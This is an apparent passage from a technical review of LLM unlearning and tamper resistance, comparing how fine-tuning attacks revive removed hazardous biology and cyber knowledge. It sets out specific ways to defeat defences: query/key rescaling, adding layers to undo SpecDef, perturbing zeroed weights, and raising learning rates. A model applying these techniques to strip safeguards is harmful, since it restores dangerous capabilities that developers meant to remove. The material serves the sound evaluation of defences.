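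The comparison is clearer when the attacker has little data. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), the attacker trains on a random tenth of the forget set, which is 1 per cent of the full dataset. The measure is extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer from its first few words. Extraction strength stayed low throughout the attack for a model trained only on the retain set, so the attack data taught that model little. It rebounded sharply for RMU with ordinary updates, and most of that rebound must therefore have come from the unlearned model itself. NPO with the paper's modified updates stayed close to the retain-only model.

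Training on harmless data is another way to rule out teaching, because the data do not contain the answers. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on general instructions unrelated to the removed knowledge, and some of that knowledge came back. This is extraction in the strict sense, even if nobody is trying to attack the model. The paper's additional training stage reduced recovery for every unlearning method tested, both with harmless instructions and with examples from the forget set.

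### One learning rate is not enough

The outcome of an attack can also depend on its settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) attacked ten earlier defences at up to five learning rates each. Each run ended when the model answered more than 60 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, or after 510 steps. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B. TAR is a defence designed specifically to resist fine-tuning.

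| Defence | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2% | 60.7% after 93 steps | 62.9% after 20 steps |
| ELM | 20.4% | 60.7% after 120 steps | 62.1% after 23 steps |
| RMU | 25.9% | 55.8% after 510 steps | 63.4% after 30 steps |
| NPO | 28.2% | 50.6% after 510 steps | 61.6% after 40 steps |
| NPO with SAM | 27.5% | 45.6% after 510 steps | 62.6% after 43 steps |
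| TAR | 29.0% | 30.7% after 510 steps | 63.8% after 66 steps |

TAR appeared to work almost perfectly at the lowest learning rate, but it lasted only 66 steps at ten times that rate. Showing resistance at one learning rate therefore proves very little, because an attacker can easily try several.

The first row of the table shows that the undefended model also improved, from 48.2 per cent to over 60, so the attack taught it something, perhaps only the format of the test. The defended models ended up well above the undefended model's starting score, and their gain beyond that score can't all be recovered knowledge. These experiments are good evidence of how quickly an attacker can get a capable model, but they do not separate extraction from relearning.

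Rosati and colleagues also propose a defence, SpecDef, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence about what information a model contains. SpecDef stretches some of the model's weight matrices and adds layers that cancel the stretching, so the model gives essentially the same answers as before, but ordinary fine-tuning becomes unstable. When the researchers applied a strong version to the ELM model from the table, every attack at every learning rate wrecked the model within about 10 steps.

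Yet SpecDef removes no information, because multiplying the stretched matrices by the added layers gives back the original weights. The protected model therefore contains exactly as much information about biology as the unprotected ELM model, which passed 60 per cent after 23 steps. Rosati and colleagues themselves prove that an attacker who knows about the change can restore fast fine-tuning by making the model larger.

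### Broken models and repaired ones

A model can also resist an attack because the model itself no longer works. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) applied the same attack to models from many unlearning methods and measured general ability alongside the removed knowledge. The attacker trained each model on 50 documents from the forget set, going through them five times, for about 63 updates. The table gives accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B before and after the attack, in per cent. General accuracy covers the MMLU subjects not closely related to the removed material.

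| Method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 69.8 | 44.2 | 65.7 |
| ATU | 69.8 → 70.5 | 44.1 → 44.0 | 65.7 → 66.5 |
| RMU | 32.9 → 69.4 | 25.9 → 44.1 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9 → 68.7 | 25.6 → 44.2 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| NPO | 52.9 → 69.4 | 27.6 → 42.9 | 62.9 → 64.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.6 → 26.6 | 26.8 → 28.7 |

After training on only 50 documents, the model unlearned with RMU answered about 460 more of the 1,273 biology questions correctly. Its score stopped almost exactly at the original model's, as one would expect if the attack restored old knowledge instead of adding new knowledge. Ataee and Triantafillou did not attack a model that had never learned the material, so the model may have learned some answers from the documents, but it is unlikely to have learned 460 answers from 50 documents.

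A small gain under attack is worth reporting only alongside the accuracy before the attack and some measure of general ability. Gradient ascent had the smallest gain in the table, but the model's general accuracy was already down to 26.8 per cent before the attack, barely above guessing, so it had lost nearly everything else too. ATU also gained almost nothing, because it had hardly changed the model. The same happened with most methods on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which still scored about 83 per cent in biology after "unlearning".

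Damage from unlearning can also make recovery look larger than it is. After gradient ascent on a different model, Zephyr-7B, the attack raised accuracy on the removed material by 16.5 percentage points, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. But general accuracy also rose, from 26.3 to 54.5 per cent, although the attacker had trained only on documents from the forget set. The attack had mostly repaired general damage to the model, restoring about 83 per cent of the lost general accuracy and 55 per cent of the lost accuracy on the removed material.

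Some of that 55 per cent may come from hazardous knowledge that survived in the weights, but some probably comes from the ability to read a question and rule out implausible answers. A model never trained on the hazardous material would have that ability too, and without such a reference model for comparison, there is no way to tell how much each contributes.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning had changed each model's sensitivity to the forget-set text. Across the 11 Llama models they attacked, those whose sensitivity had changed more tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. A model that has lost more accuracy also has more to regain, so this does not show that bigger changes make unlearning less durable. But it does undermine the idea that a large internal change indicates thorough removal. The attack used a single budget, and a stronger attack would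 probably have recovered more.

### Methods built to resist

Several methods, including PARS, aim to make relearning harder. One of the more successful is minor component unlearning (MCU), from Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. For forget-set text, hidden states vary mostly along a few directions that many examples share, called dominant components. They found that ordinary unlearning mainly moved the hidden states along these directions, and that relearning attacks often reversed more than 90 per cent of the movement. Changes along the remaining directions, the minor components, were harder to reverse.

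Their explanation treats the network as approximately linear. After T steps of an attack, the share of the change along direction k that the attack has reversed is roughly

1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance of the hidden states along that direction and c is a constant. Suppose 50 steps reverse 95 per cent of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same 50 steps reverse only about 3 per cent, and the attacker would need 5,000 steps to reach 95. Xiao and colleagues also argue that the training signal along minor components tends to cancel out across examples, so that even a long attack could not reliably restore them.

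MCU therefore removes the dominant components from the calculation that drives unlearning, so the changes fall on the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues tested it with the same split as Deeb and Roger, in which the attacker trained on 80 per cent of the removed facts and the test used the other 20 per cent. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. CIR, an earlier technique, also avoids dominant components but works on the weight updates instead.

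| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Event years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

In the last row, the model scored within seven points of guessing on all three datasets after the attack, and its MMLU score was at most 1.3 points below the original model's. Most of the improvement came from CIR, though. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking without CIR lowered the post-attack cybersecurity score only from 55.8 to 52.0 per cent.

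Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after the attack. On cybersecurity, adding MCU to the CIR version cut this gap from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of the reduction came from a higher score before the attack. The CIR version alone scored 20.2 per cent before the attack, which is worse than guessing and so may itself be a sign of leftover information. The score after the attack is a better basis for comparison.

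The results also depend on how many dominant components the developer removes from the calculation. In biology, accuracy after the attack was 36.7 per cent with two removed and 24.3 per cent with four. A developer would need to run the attack to choose this number, and might then pick one that happens to work against that particular attack.

The last method in the table may have left the knowledge in the weights and created the situation in which Deeb and Roger expected their attack to fail. Xiao and colleagues describe minor components as storing information specific to individual examples. If unlearning disrupts each fact along its own directions, training on four fifths of the facts may not repair the rest, even if the weights still contain them. The formula is also consistent with this explanation, since it predicts slow recovery along minor components without measuring how much information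 the weights have lost. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or reducing the precision of the model's weights, both of which can also revive unlearned knowledge.

### Models that never learned the material

Leaving dangerous documents out of pretraining avoids the question of what unlearning has hidden. For *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter for text related to biological threats. The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two blocklisted terms, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4 per cent in the final phase. A weaker version used a classifier to let some documents back into the final phase. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

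The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than guessing on a version of WMDP's biology questions without listed options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP biology documents, which are 24,453 scientific texts. The team reported substantial resistance to relearning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood.

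O'Brien and colleagues compared filtered models with models protected by circuit breaking, a defence applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations when it detects the target knowledge. They fine-tuned both kinds of model on ordinary Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models the answers, so the model with circuit breaking must have had them before the fine-tuning.

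O'Brien and colleagues caution that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, and note that WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. Their filtered models could also answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.

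Not all later tests supported the claim of resistance. The strongly filtered model scored 40.8 per cent on Rosati and colleagues' version of the biology questions before they attacked it. At one learning rate, 510 training steps raised the score only to 47.6 per cent, but at three times that rate, 126 steps raised it to 61.8 per cent. They also found that rescaling a model's weights can speed up attacks on earlier defences.

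The learning rate in the original experiment was between these two, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 126 steps and 10,000. The training data or the form of the test may also have differed. Filtering still did better than unlearning in the new test, where the nine defences applied after pretraining lasted only 20 to 66 steps at the higher rate. That comparison is not quite fair, because those defences protected a Llama model that was more capable to begin with.

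These results do not show that the filtered model contained the knowledge, because the attack supplied training data. The 126 steps measure how quickly the model relearned. They would be evidence that the attack extracted existing knowledge only if a model with even less exposure to the material had learned it much more slowly.

### Keeping the knowledge in one place

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous documents, and a classifier will miss some. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) use selective gradient masking (SGTM), which lets the model learn the dangerous material but confines it to a small set of reserved weights that are deleted after training. When the model trains on a document labelled as dangerous, only the reserved weights change. When the document is labelled as safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to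 work without them. Documents with no clear label can change any weight.

The method seems to work even with incomplete labels. One test tried to remove Spanish from a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, but a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the deletion, the model's Spanish was as good as that of an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled text had, in effect, leaked into the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues suggest that once the reserved weights begin to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also tends to change those weights most.

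The relearning test used models with 254 million parameters that were trained on English Wikipedia and had biology removed. Each model was then fine-tuned on an even mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology articles as well as a model from which biology was never removed.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
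| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The filtered models provide the control that many relearning experiments lack. A model with almost no exposure to biology articles needed 325 steps and the RMU model needed only 50, so the RMU model must have had a large head start. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens (3.7 per cent of 3.7 billion). The SGTM model used about two thirds of that amount to relearn the subject, while the RMU model used about a tenth.

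SGTM also made the model slightly worse at everything else, which could have slowed its relearning. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, whose general ability matched that of the SGTM model. In the later stages of fine-tuning, the SGTM model recovered at the same rate as the model whose filter had removed only biology articles. The safest conclusion is that SGTM resists relearning about as well as filtering does. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the test measured only how well they predicted text. It did not show whether a large model treated this way could still help someone with a dangerous task.

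## Can a model hold no information about a task and still relearn it quickly?

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati and colleagues prove that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in one update. This is possible because the speed of learning depends on how training moves the weights as well as on what information they contain. The filtered models that Shilov and colleagues trained relearned biology far more slowly than the RMU model, but the proof shows that a model with nothing left to recover will not always be slow to relearn.

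### A guarantee about speed

A claim about relearning speed has to specify the attack, including which weights it trains, the optimiser, the step size and the data. For a given attack, the recovery time is the smallest number of updates that brings the average loss on the attacker's data to a chosen threshold ε or below. If the loss never reaches ε, the recovery time is infinite.

A certificate is a number B that the developer calculates from some property of the released model, such as the information it contains. It must satisfy

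B ≤ recovery time

for every model with that property and every attack in a stated family. For example, a developer might hope to prove that any model with less than 0.1 bits of information about a task needs at least 10,000 updates to learn it. A certificate of one update is worthless, since a model that can't yet do the task always needs at least one.

Like failed searches for a revealing prompt, slow attacks cannot supply such a number, because a better attack might be faster.

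### Same answers, different speeds

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Suppose a model with weights u and v outputs u × v × X, where X is either +1 or −1, and the attacker wants the output to equal X. The loss is ½(uv − 1)², so training has to increase uv to 1.

In one version of the model, u and v are both 0.1. In another, u is 1 and v is 0.01. The product is 0.01 either way, so the two versions give identical answers. But after one gradient descent update with a step size of 0.1, the product is 0.012 in the version with equal weights and 0.109 in the other. The product moves about 48 times as far in the unequal version because the gradient for v is proportional to u.

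Multiplying one block of weights by α and dividing another by α can leave a model's function unchanged. When it does, according to the general rule from Rosati and colleagues, plain gradient descent behaves as if the weights had not been rescaled but the learning rate were α² times smaller for the first block and α² times larger for the second.

Transformers allow this kind of rescaling. Their attention layers compare positions in a text by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector, and only the product affects the output. An attacker can therefore multiply all the query weights by 8 and divide all the key weights by 8 without changing any answer. This takes one pass through those weights and no training data.

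Rescaling is reversible, so by the data processing inequality it leaves mutual information unchanged. A certificate based only on information must therefore give the same number for every rescaled version of a model, and that number cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest version. The certificate could still be useful if every version relearned the task slowly. Rosati and colleagues rule this out by constructing a model that contains no information about the task and learns it quickly.

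### From nothing to a perfect score in one update

The model has a single relevant weight, a, and its output is aX. Again, X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the right answer Y is X. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so the output is always 0 and carries no information about Y.

The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One update of gradient descent with a step size of 1 gives

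a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1,

and the model now answers every question correctly.

The weights contain no information about the excluded training data either. If the developer trains a second weight on harmless data for a useful task and never trains a, then a is 0 whatever the excluded data contained. Since this model recovers in one update, no certificate based only on either kind of information can guarantee that recovery takes more than one update when that information is zero.

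The model learns quickly because its input already has the right form, and training only has to set one number. Real models also start with many abilities that help them learn a new task. For example, removing all of a language model's knowledge of a particular virus leaves intact its ability to read English and its knowledge of general biology.

The example gives the opposite result if the output is changed slightly to abX, with two weights a and b. The output is zero whether the model is released at (a, b) = (0, 1) or at (0, 0), so in both cases the model contains no information about the answer. From (0, 1), one update with a step size of 1 leads to (1, 1) and a perfect score. From (0, 0), gradient descent never moves, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is zero.

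An unlearning method that only drives the output to zero could end at either point. A model released at (0, 0) still isn't secure, because an attacker can edit the weights directly. If the attacker adds 0.01 to both weights, gradient descent can start, and the loss falls below 0.001 in seven updates.

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use zero gradients as a practical defence. They insert a layer near the end of a language model that blocks the gradients from harmful examples, and an adapter that restores the model's normal output. In six tests, fine-tuning on harmful examples left the success rate of attacks close to its original level. But they assume that the attacker cannot remove, bypass or retrain the protected layer. A provider would have to enforce this, for example by encrypting that part of the model, so the defence does not cover models released with every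 weight open to editing.

### All of the information and almost no head start

The reverse is also possible, as Rosati and colleagues show with a model whose only parameter, θ, is also its output. The model starts at θ = 0 and trains on ten examples with a step size of 0.1. One example has the label Y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the other nine have the label 0.

If the Y example comes last, training ends with θ at +0.1 or −0.1. If it comes first, each of the nine later examples shrinks θ by 10%, leaving it at about +0.039 or −0.039. The weight contains the full bit about Y in both cases, because its sign gives the answer.

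An attacker now fine-tunes on the Y example with a step size of 0.1 until the loss is at most 0.01. The number of updates is

log(starting loss / 0.01) / (−2 log 0.9), rounded up.

This gives 18 updates if the example came last in the original training and 19 if it came first. So order can change recovery time while the information stays the same, though here only by one update. A model that never saw the example also needs 19 updates, so a full bit of information saves the attacker at most one update.

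The gap is larger with a step size of 0.5 in training and 0.01 in the attack. Recovery then takes 126 updates if the example came last and 195 if it came first, the same as for the model that never saw it. Yet someone who knows how the developer trained the model can read Y from the sign of θ without fine-tuning.

The researchers also varied the training order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. Recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later. On news classification, the speedup came mostly near the end of training, and on a text-generation task it was small. They did not measure the information in these models, so only the one-number example shows that order matters when information is constant.

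### Rescaling the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered Deep Ignorance models resisted relearning for up to 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues tested whether rescaling would speed up an attack on one of these models. The rescaling multiplies the query weights by α and divides the key weights by α. They fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates, using plain gradient descent on small batches, and kept another 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

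| Model | α | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rescaling raised the filtered model's training accuracy from 58.5 to 69.3 per cent, about level with the unfiltered model's. Its held-out accuracy also rose but stayed six points below the unfiltered model's. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of a capability, because a model can do well on training questions by memorising their answers. But with only 100 held-out questions, each score has a sampling error of about five points, so it is unclear whether a real gap remains.

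The paper concludes that filtering may have little or no effect on resistance once one allows for rescaling. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment did not include the unfiltered model at α = 8. An attacker who can rescale the filtered model can also rescale the unfiltered one, which might then learn faster too. A fair test would compare the two models, each at the α where it learns fastest.

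The unfiltered model at α = 1/24 better supports a narrower claim, that a developer could make a model look resistant without removing anything, as with SpecDef. Its training data included all the biology, yet under this attack it learned more slowly than the filtered model. In this case, an attacker could reverse the change in seconds.

In a smaller experiment, Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a language model with two transformer layers, to tell world news from business news and then made it unlearn the distinction. Its accuracy fell from 91.7 per cent to 53.4, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In one run, relearning took 280 updates, but rescaling with α = 32 cut this to 25.

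Across three runs without rescaling, relearning took 252 updates on average, while a pretrained copy that had never learned the distinction needed only about 75. A lack of information cannot explain this gap, so the unlearning must have made the weights harder to train. The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained copy had not learned to classify the other news categories either.

### Could ordinary tuning do the same?

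All of these rescaling attacks used plain gradient descent, and the α² rule applies only to that method. Adam, one of the most common optimisers, divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a rescaling of 8 would change the effective learning rates by a factor of roughly 8 instead of 64. This could weaken the effect in practice, but the one-update example still works. Adam's first step moves a weight by almost exactly the learning rate, so a rate of 1 also takes the weight a from 0 to 1.

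Rescaling also has some of the same effect as tuning the learning rate, since an attacker could get the same result by giving the query and key weights separate learning rates. Ordinary tuning might therefore have produced some of the measured gains. The attack on the Deep Ignorance models used only one learning rate. For BERT-Tiny, the researchers tried three rates, and the highest worked best both with and without rescaling, so a higher rate without rescaling might have needed fewer than 280 updates.

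This makes it less clear that rescaling itself is a powerful attack, but a certificate must still hold for every learning rate the attacker might choose.

The experimental evidence is also thin, though the proof doesn't depend on it. The BERT-Tiny comparison comes from one run, and the three runs on each Deep Ignorance model differ only in the order of the questions. An attack of 293 updates cannot show what would happen after 10,000, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on scientific texts instead of test questions. So the new experiment does not refute their result, but it does show that recovery time depends heavily on details unrelated to information.

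### The attacker still has to bring the answers

The one-update attack works only because the attacker's examples contain the right answers. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the right rule is Y = X or Y = −X. The model at a = 0 is the same in both cases. If the attacker's examples follow Y = −X, the slope of the loss at a = 0 is +1, and one update takes a to −1. The model learns either rule equally fast, but without examples the attacker can only guess which is right.

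Fast relearning is therefore compatible with the guarantee against extraction, which limits only what the model can add to the attacker's own data. In this example, a single labelled question reveals the result of the coin toss. The model gives the attacker no further information, but it lets the attacker turn that result into a working skill with one update.

Rosati and colleagues ran a similar test on Pythia-14M, which learned 128 random pairings of items and words. Depending on the rescaling, learning took between 865 and 1,825 updates. Rescaling roughly halved the time, but the attacker still had to supply all the pairings in the training data because they were random.

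Rupa and Andy tried both kinds of attack on a small model that they had edited to stop reciting a memorised secret. Fine-tuning on the secret itself brought it back within one to three updates, depending on which weights they had edited. When they instead fine-tuned on background text that never mentioned the secret, the edited model gave it a probability below 0.3 per cent throughout 50 updates. But a probe still recognised the memorised text every time, so the failed extraction doesn't prove that the secret was gone from the weights.

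The protection gained by removing all information about a task therefore depends on how hard it is for an attacker to find training data. If the removed knowledge is in a textbook, an attacker can train the model on that textbook, so the developer needs a guarantee about how quickly the model can relearn it. Recovery time hardly matters if the knowledge is a secret that exists nowhere else, because the attacker has nothing to train on.

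### Can curvature slow an attack down?

Some researchers have tried to limit how fast a model relearns through the shape of the loss instead. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move. High curvature in one direction forces an attacker to take small steps, because large ones overshoot. If other directions are much flatter, those small steps make slow progress along them. The condition number κ is the ratio of the highest curvature to the lowest.

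*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines an "immunized" model by this ratio, κ. The attacker keeps the model's features fixed and trains a new linear layer on top. The features must make κ much larger for the harmful task than it would be on the raw data, without making it larger for useful tasks or damaging the model's performance. This is possible only if the data for the harmful and useful tasks differ enough. If both vary most along the same directions, in the same order, no choice of features can slow one task and speed up the other.

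The definition relies on a standard result for strongly convex losses:

squared distance after t updates ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ × squared distance at the start.

At κ = 100, the right-hand side takes about 460 updates to fall to 1 per cent of its starting value. At κ = 10,000, it takes about 46,000. The right-hand side is an upper limit on the remaining distance, so training needs at most that many updates to get that close and could need far fewer.

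The loss 50x² + ½y² has its minimum at x = y = 0. The curvature is 100 along x and 1 along y, so κ is 100. If the released model starts at x = 1 and y = 0, the gradient is 100 along x and zero along y, so one update with a step size of 0.01 reaches the minimum exactly. The shallow direction would slow the attack only if the attacker had to move along it.

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, make the same objection and prove a lower limit on the remaining loss. It has the form

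loss after t updates ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ × starting loss − a sum over the squared gradients,

where loss means the excess over its minimum. Large gradients make the limit weaker, so a high κ is not enough.

The published formula omits the first gradient from the sum, presumably by mistake. In the example above, the formula implies that 97 per cent of the loss remains after an update that removes all of it. Including the first gradient fixes this, but the limit is then negative and guarantees nothing. The limit also depends on gradients that appear only during the attack, so a developer cannot calculate it from the released model alone.

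Nguyen and colleagues turn the idea into a training method, BECON, which raises κ and is also meant to reduce the gradients on harmful data. They combined it with NPO to unlearn WMDP's biology material. After three passes of relearning, the model trained with both methods scored 26 per cent on the biology questions, while the one trained with NPO alone scored 51 per cent. When the attacker trained on 60 examples, the scores were 36 per cent with both methods and 63 per cent with NPO alone.

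BECON's protection faded under longer attacks. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on harmful instructions and measured how often it gave harmful responses. With BECON, the rate was 1 per cent after five passes through the data, 27 per cent after 20 and 53 per cent after 100. With two earlier defences, it ended at 55 and 56 per cent. They conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it.

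Small gradients are a weak defence if the attacker can raise the learning rate. Rosati and colleagues show this with a news classifier on top of Pythia-160M. They set one matrix to zero, which made the classifier's internal representation constant, so it contained no information about the topic. They then multiplied the layer before it by a scale s, which shrinks the gradients for the zeroed matrix.

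With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier typically reached 70 per cent accuracy after one update at s = 1, but took 306 updates at s = 0.02. Raising the rate to 250 at s = 0.02 cancels the scaling exactly, so the attack would again take one update. But the layers on either side of the zeroed matrix had already learned the news topics, so this experiment does not show how fast a model could learn them from scratch.

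Certificates based on curvature have another weakness, because some measures of curvature change when the model's behaviour does not. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studies one such measure, which researchers use to certify that small changes won't alter a classifier's predictions. Adding the same vector to every row of the final layer can make the measure arbitrarily large without changing any predictions. Opazo does not study fine-tuning attacks, but a certificate against them would have the same problem if it relied on such a measure.

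### Making the model larger to undo the defence

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, the paper that introduced SpecDef, also relies on curvature. Rosati and colleagues prove that stretching a weight matrix can raise a lower bound on the loss's maximum curvature, as long as the matrix is aligned well enough with adjacent weight matrices. With enough stretching, the largest stable learning rate becomes too small to have any effect. Many language models already stop learning at rates below about 10⁻⁶.

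The paper's theory does not turn high curvature into a minimum recovery time. Its formula for ordinary gradient descent gives the number of updates as

(L × distance to the solution / ε)²,

where L is an upper limit on the curvature and ε is the target size of the gradient. But this many updates are enough to reach the target, not necessarily required. In the earlier example L is 100 and the distance is 1. For ε = 0.01 the formula gives 100 million updates, although one is enough.

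Rosati and colleagues also prove a limit on defences of this kind. If the data and the network's other components are bounded in the usual ways, only the weight matrices can make curvature arbitrarily high. An attacker can split each stretched matrix into k matrices whose product is the original. If the largest stretch was M, each new matrix needs a stretch of only M^(1/k). For example, splitting a stretch of one million across three matrices leaves a stretch of 100 in each.

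The test used a Llama model with eight billion parameters in which SpecDef had stretched one layer. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at the end of each attack. "Broke down" means the model's prediction error on ordinary text at least doubled.

| Layers the attacker added | Stretch of 100,000 | Stretch of 1 million | Stretch of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16%, broke down | 15%, broke down | 18%, broke down |
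| 1 | 62% after 130 updates | 21%, broke down | 17%, broke down |
| 2 | 61% after 80 updates | 60% after 100 updates | 17%, broke down |
| 3 | 61% after 30 updates | 61% after 30 updates | 61% after 30 updates |

The results fit the theory closely. The attack failed whenever the stretch per matrix was 1,000 or more and succeeded whenever it was 316 or less. The defender has to increase the stretch many times over to force the attacker to add one more layer.

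The attack takes more parameters and time when the defender stretches every layer. For a small model with 360 million parameters, undoing a stretch of 100,000 took about four times as many parameters, and undoing a stretch of 10 million took about ten times as many. At the larger stretch, each update took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Rosati and colleagues expect these added requirements to deter only attackers with little skill or money. An attacker can avoid them against the published form of SpecDef by merging the compensating layers back into the stretched matrices.

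The paper claims at one point that this attack works against any method that slows fine-tuning by changing its rate of convergence, but the theorem covers fewer methods. For example, the model released at (0, 0) never learns by gradient descent, and its curvature is at most 1, so splitting matrices would not help the attacker. The attacker could instead get round that defence by adding 0.01 to each weight.

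A valid certificate would have to limit the progress that any permitted attack can make over all its updates. In the simplest case, suppose that no weights within a distance D of the released model can do the task, and that each update moves the weights by at most r. Recovery then takes at least D / r updates, which is 1,000 if D is 10 and r is 0.01. A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers could enforce the limit r, but someone who has downloaded the weights can take steps of any size. Even the company would have to prove that no setting of the model's billions of weights within distance D can do the task.
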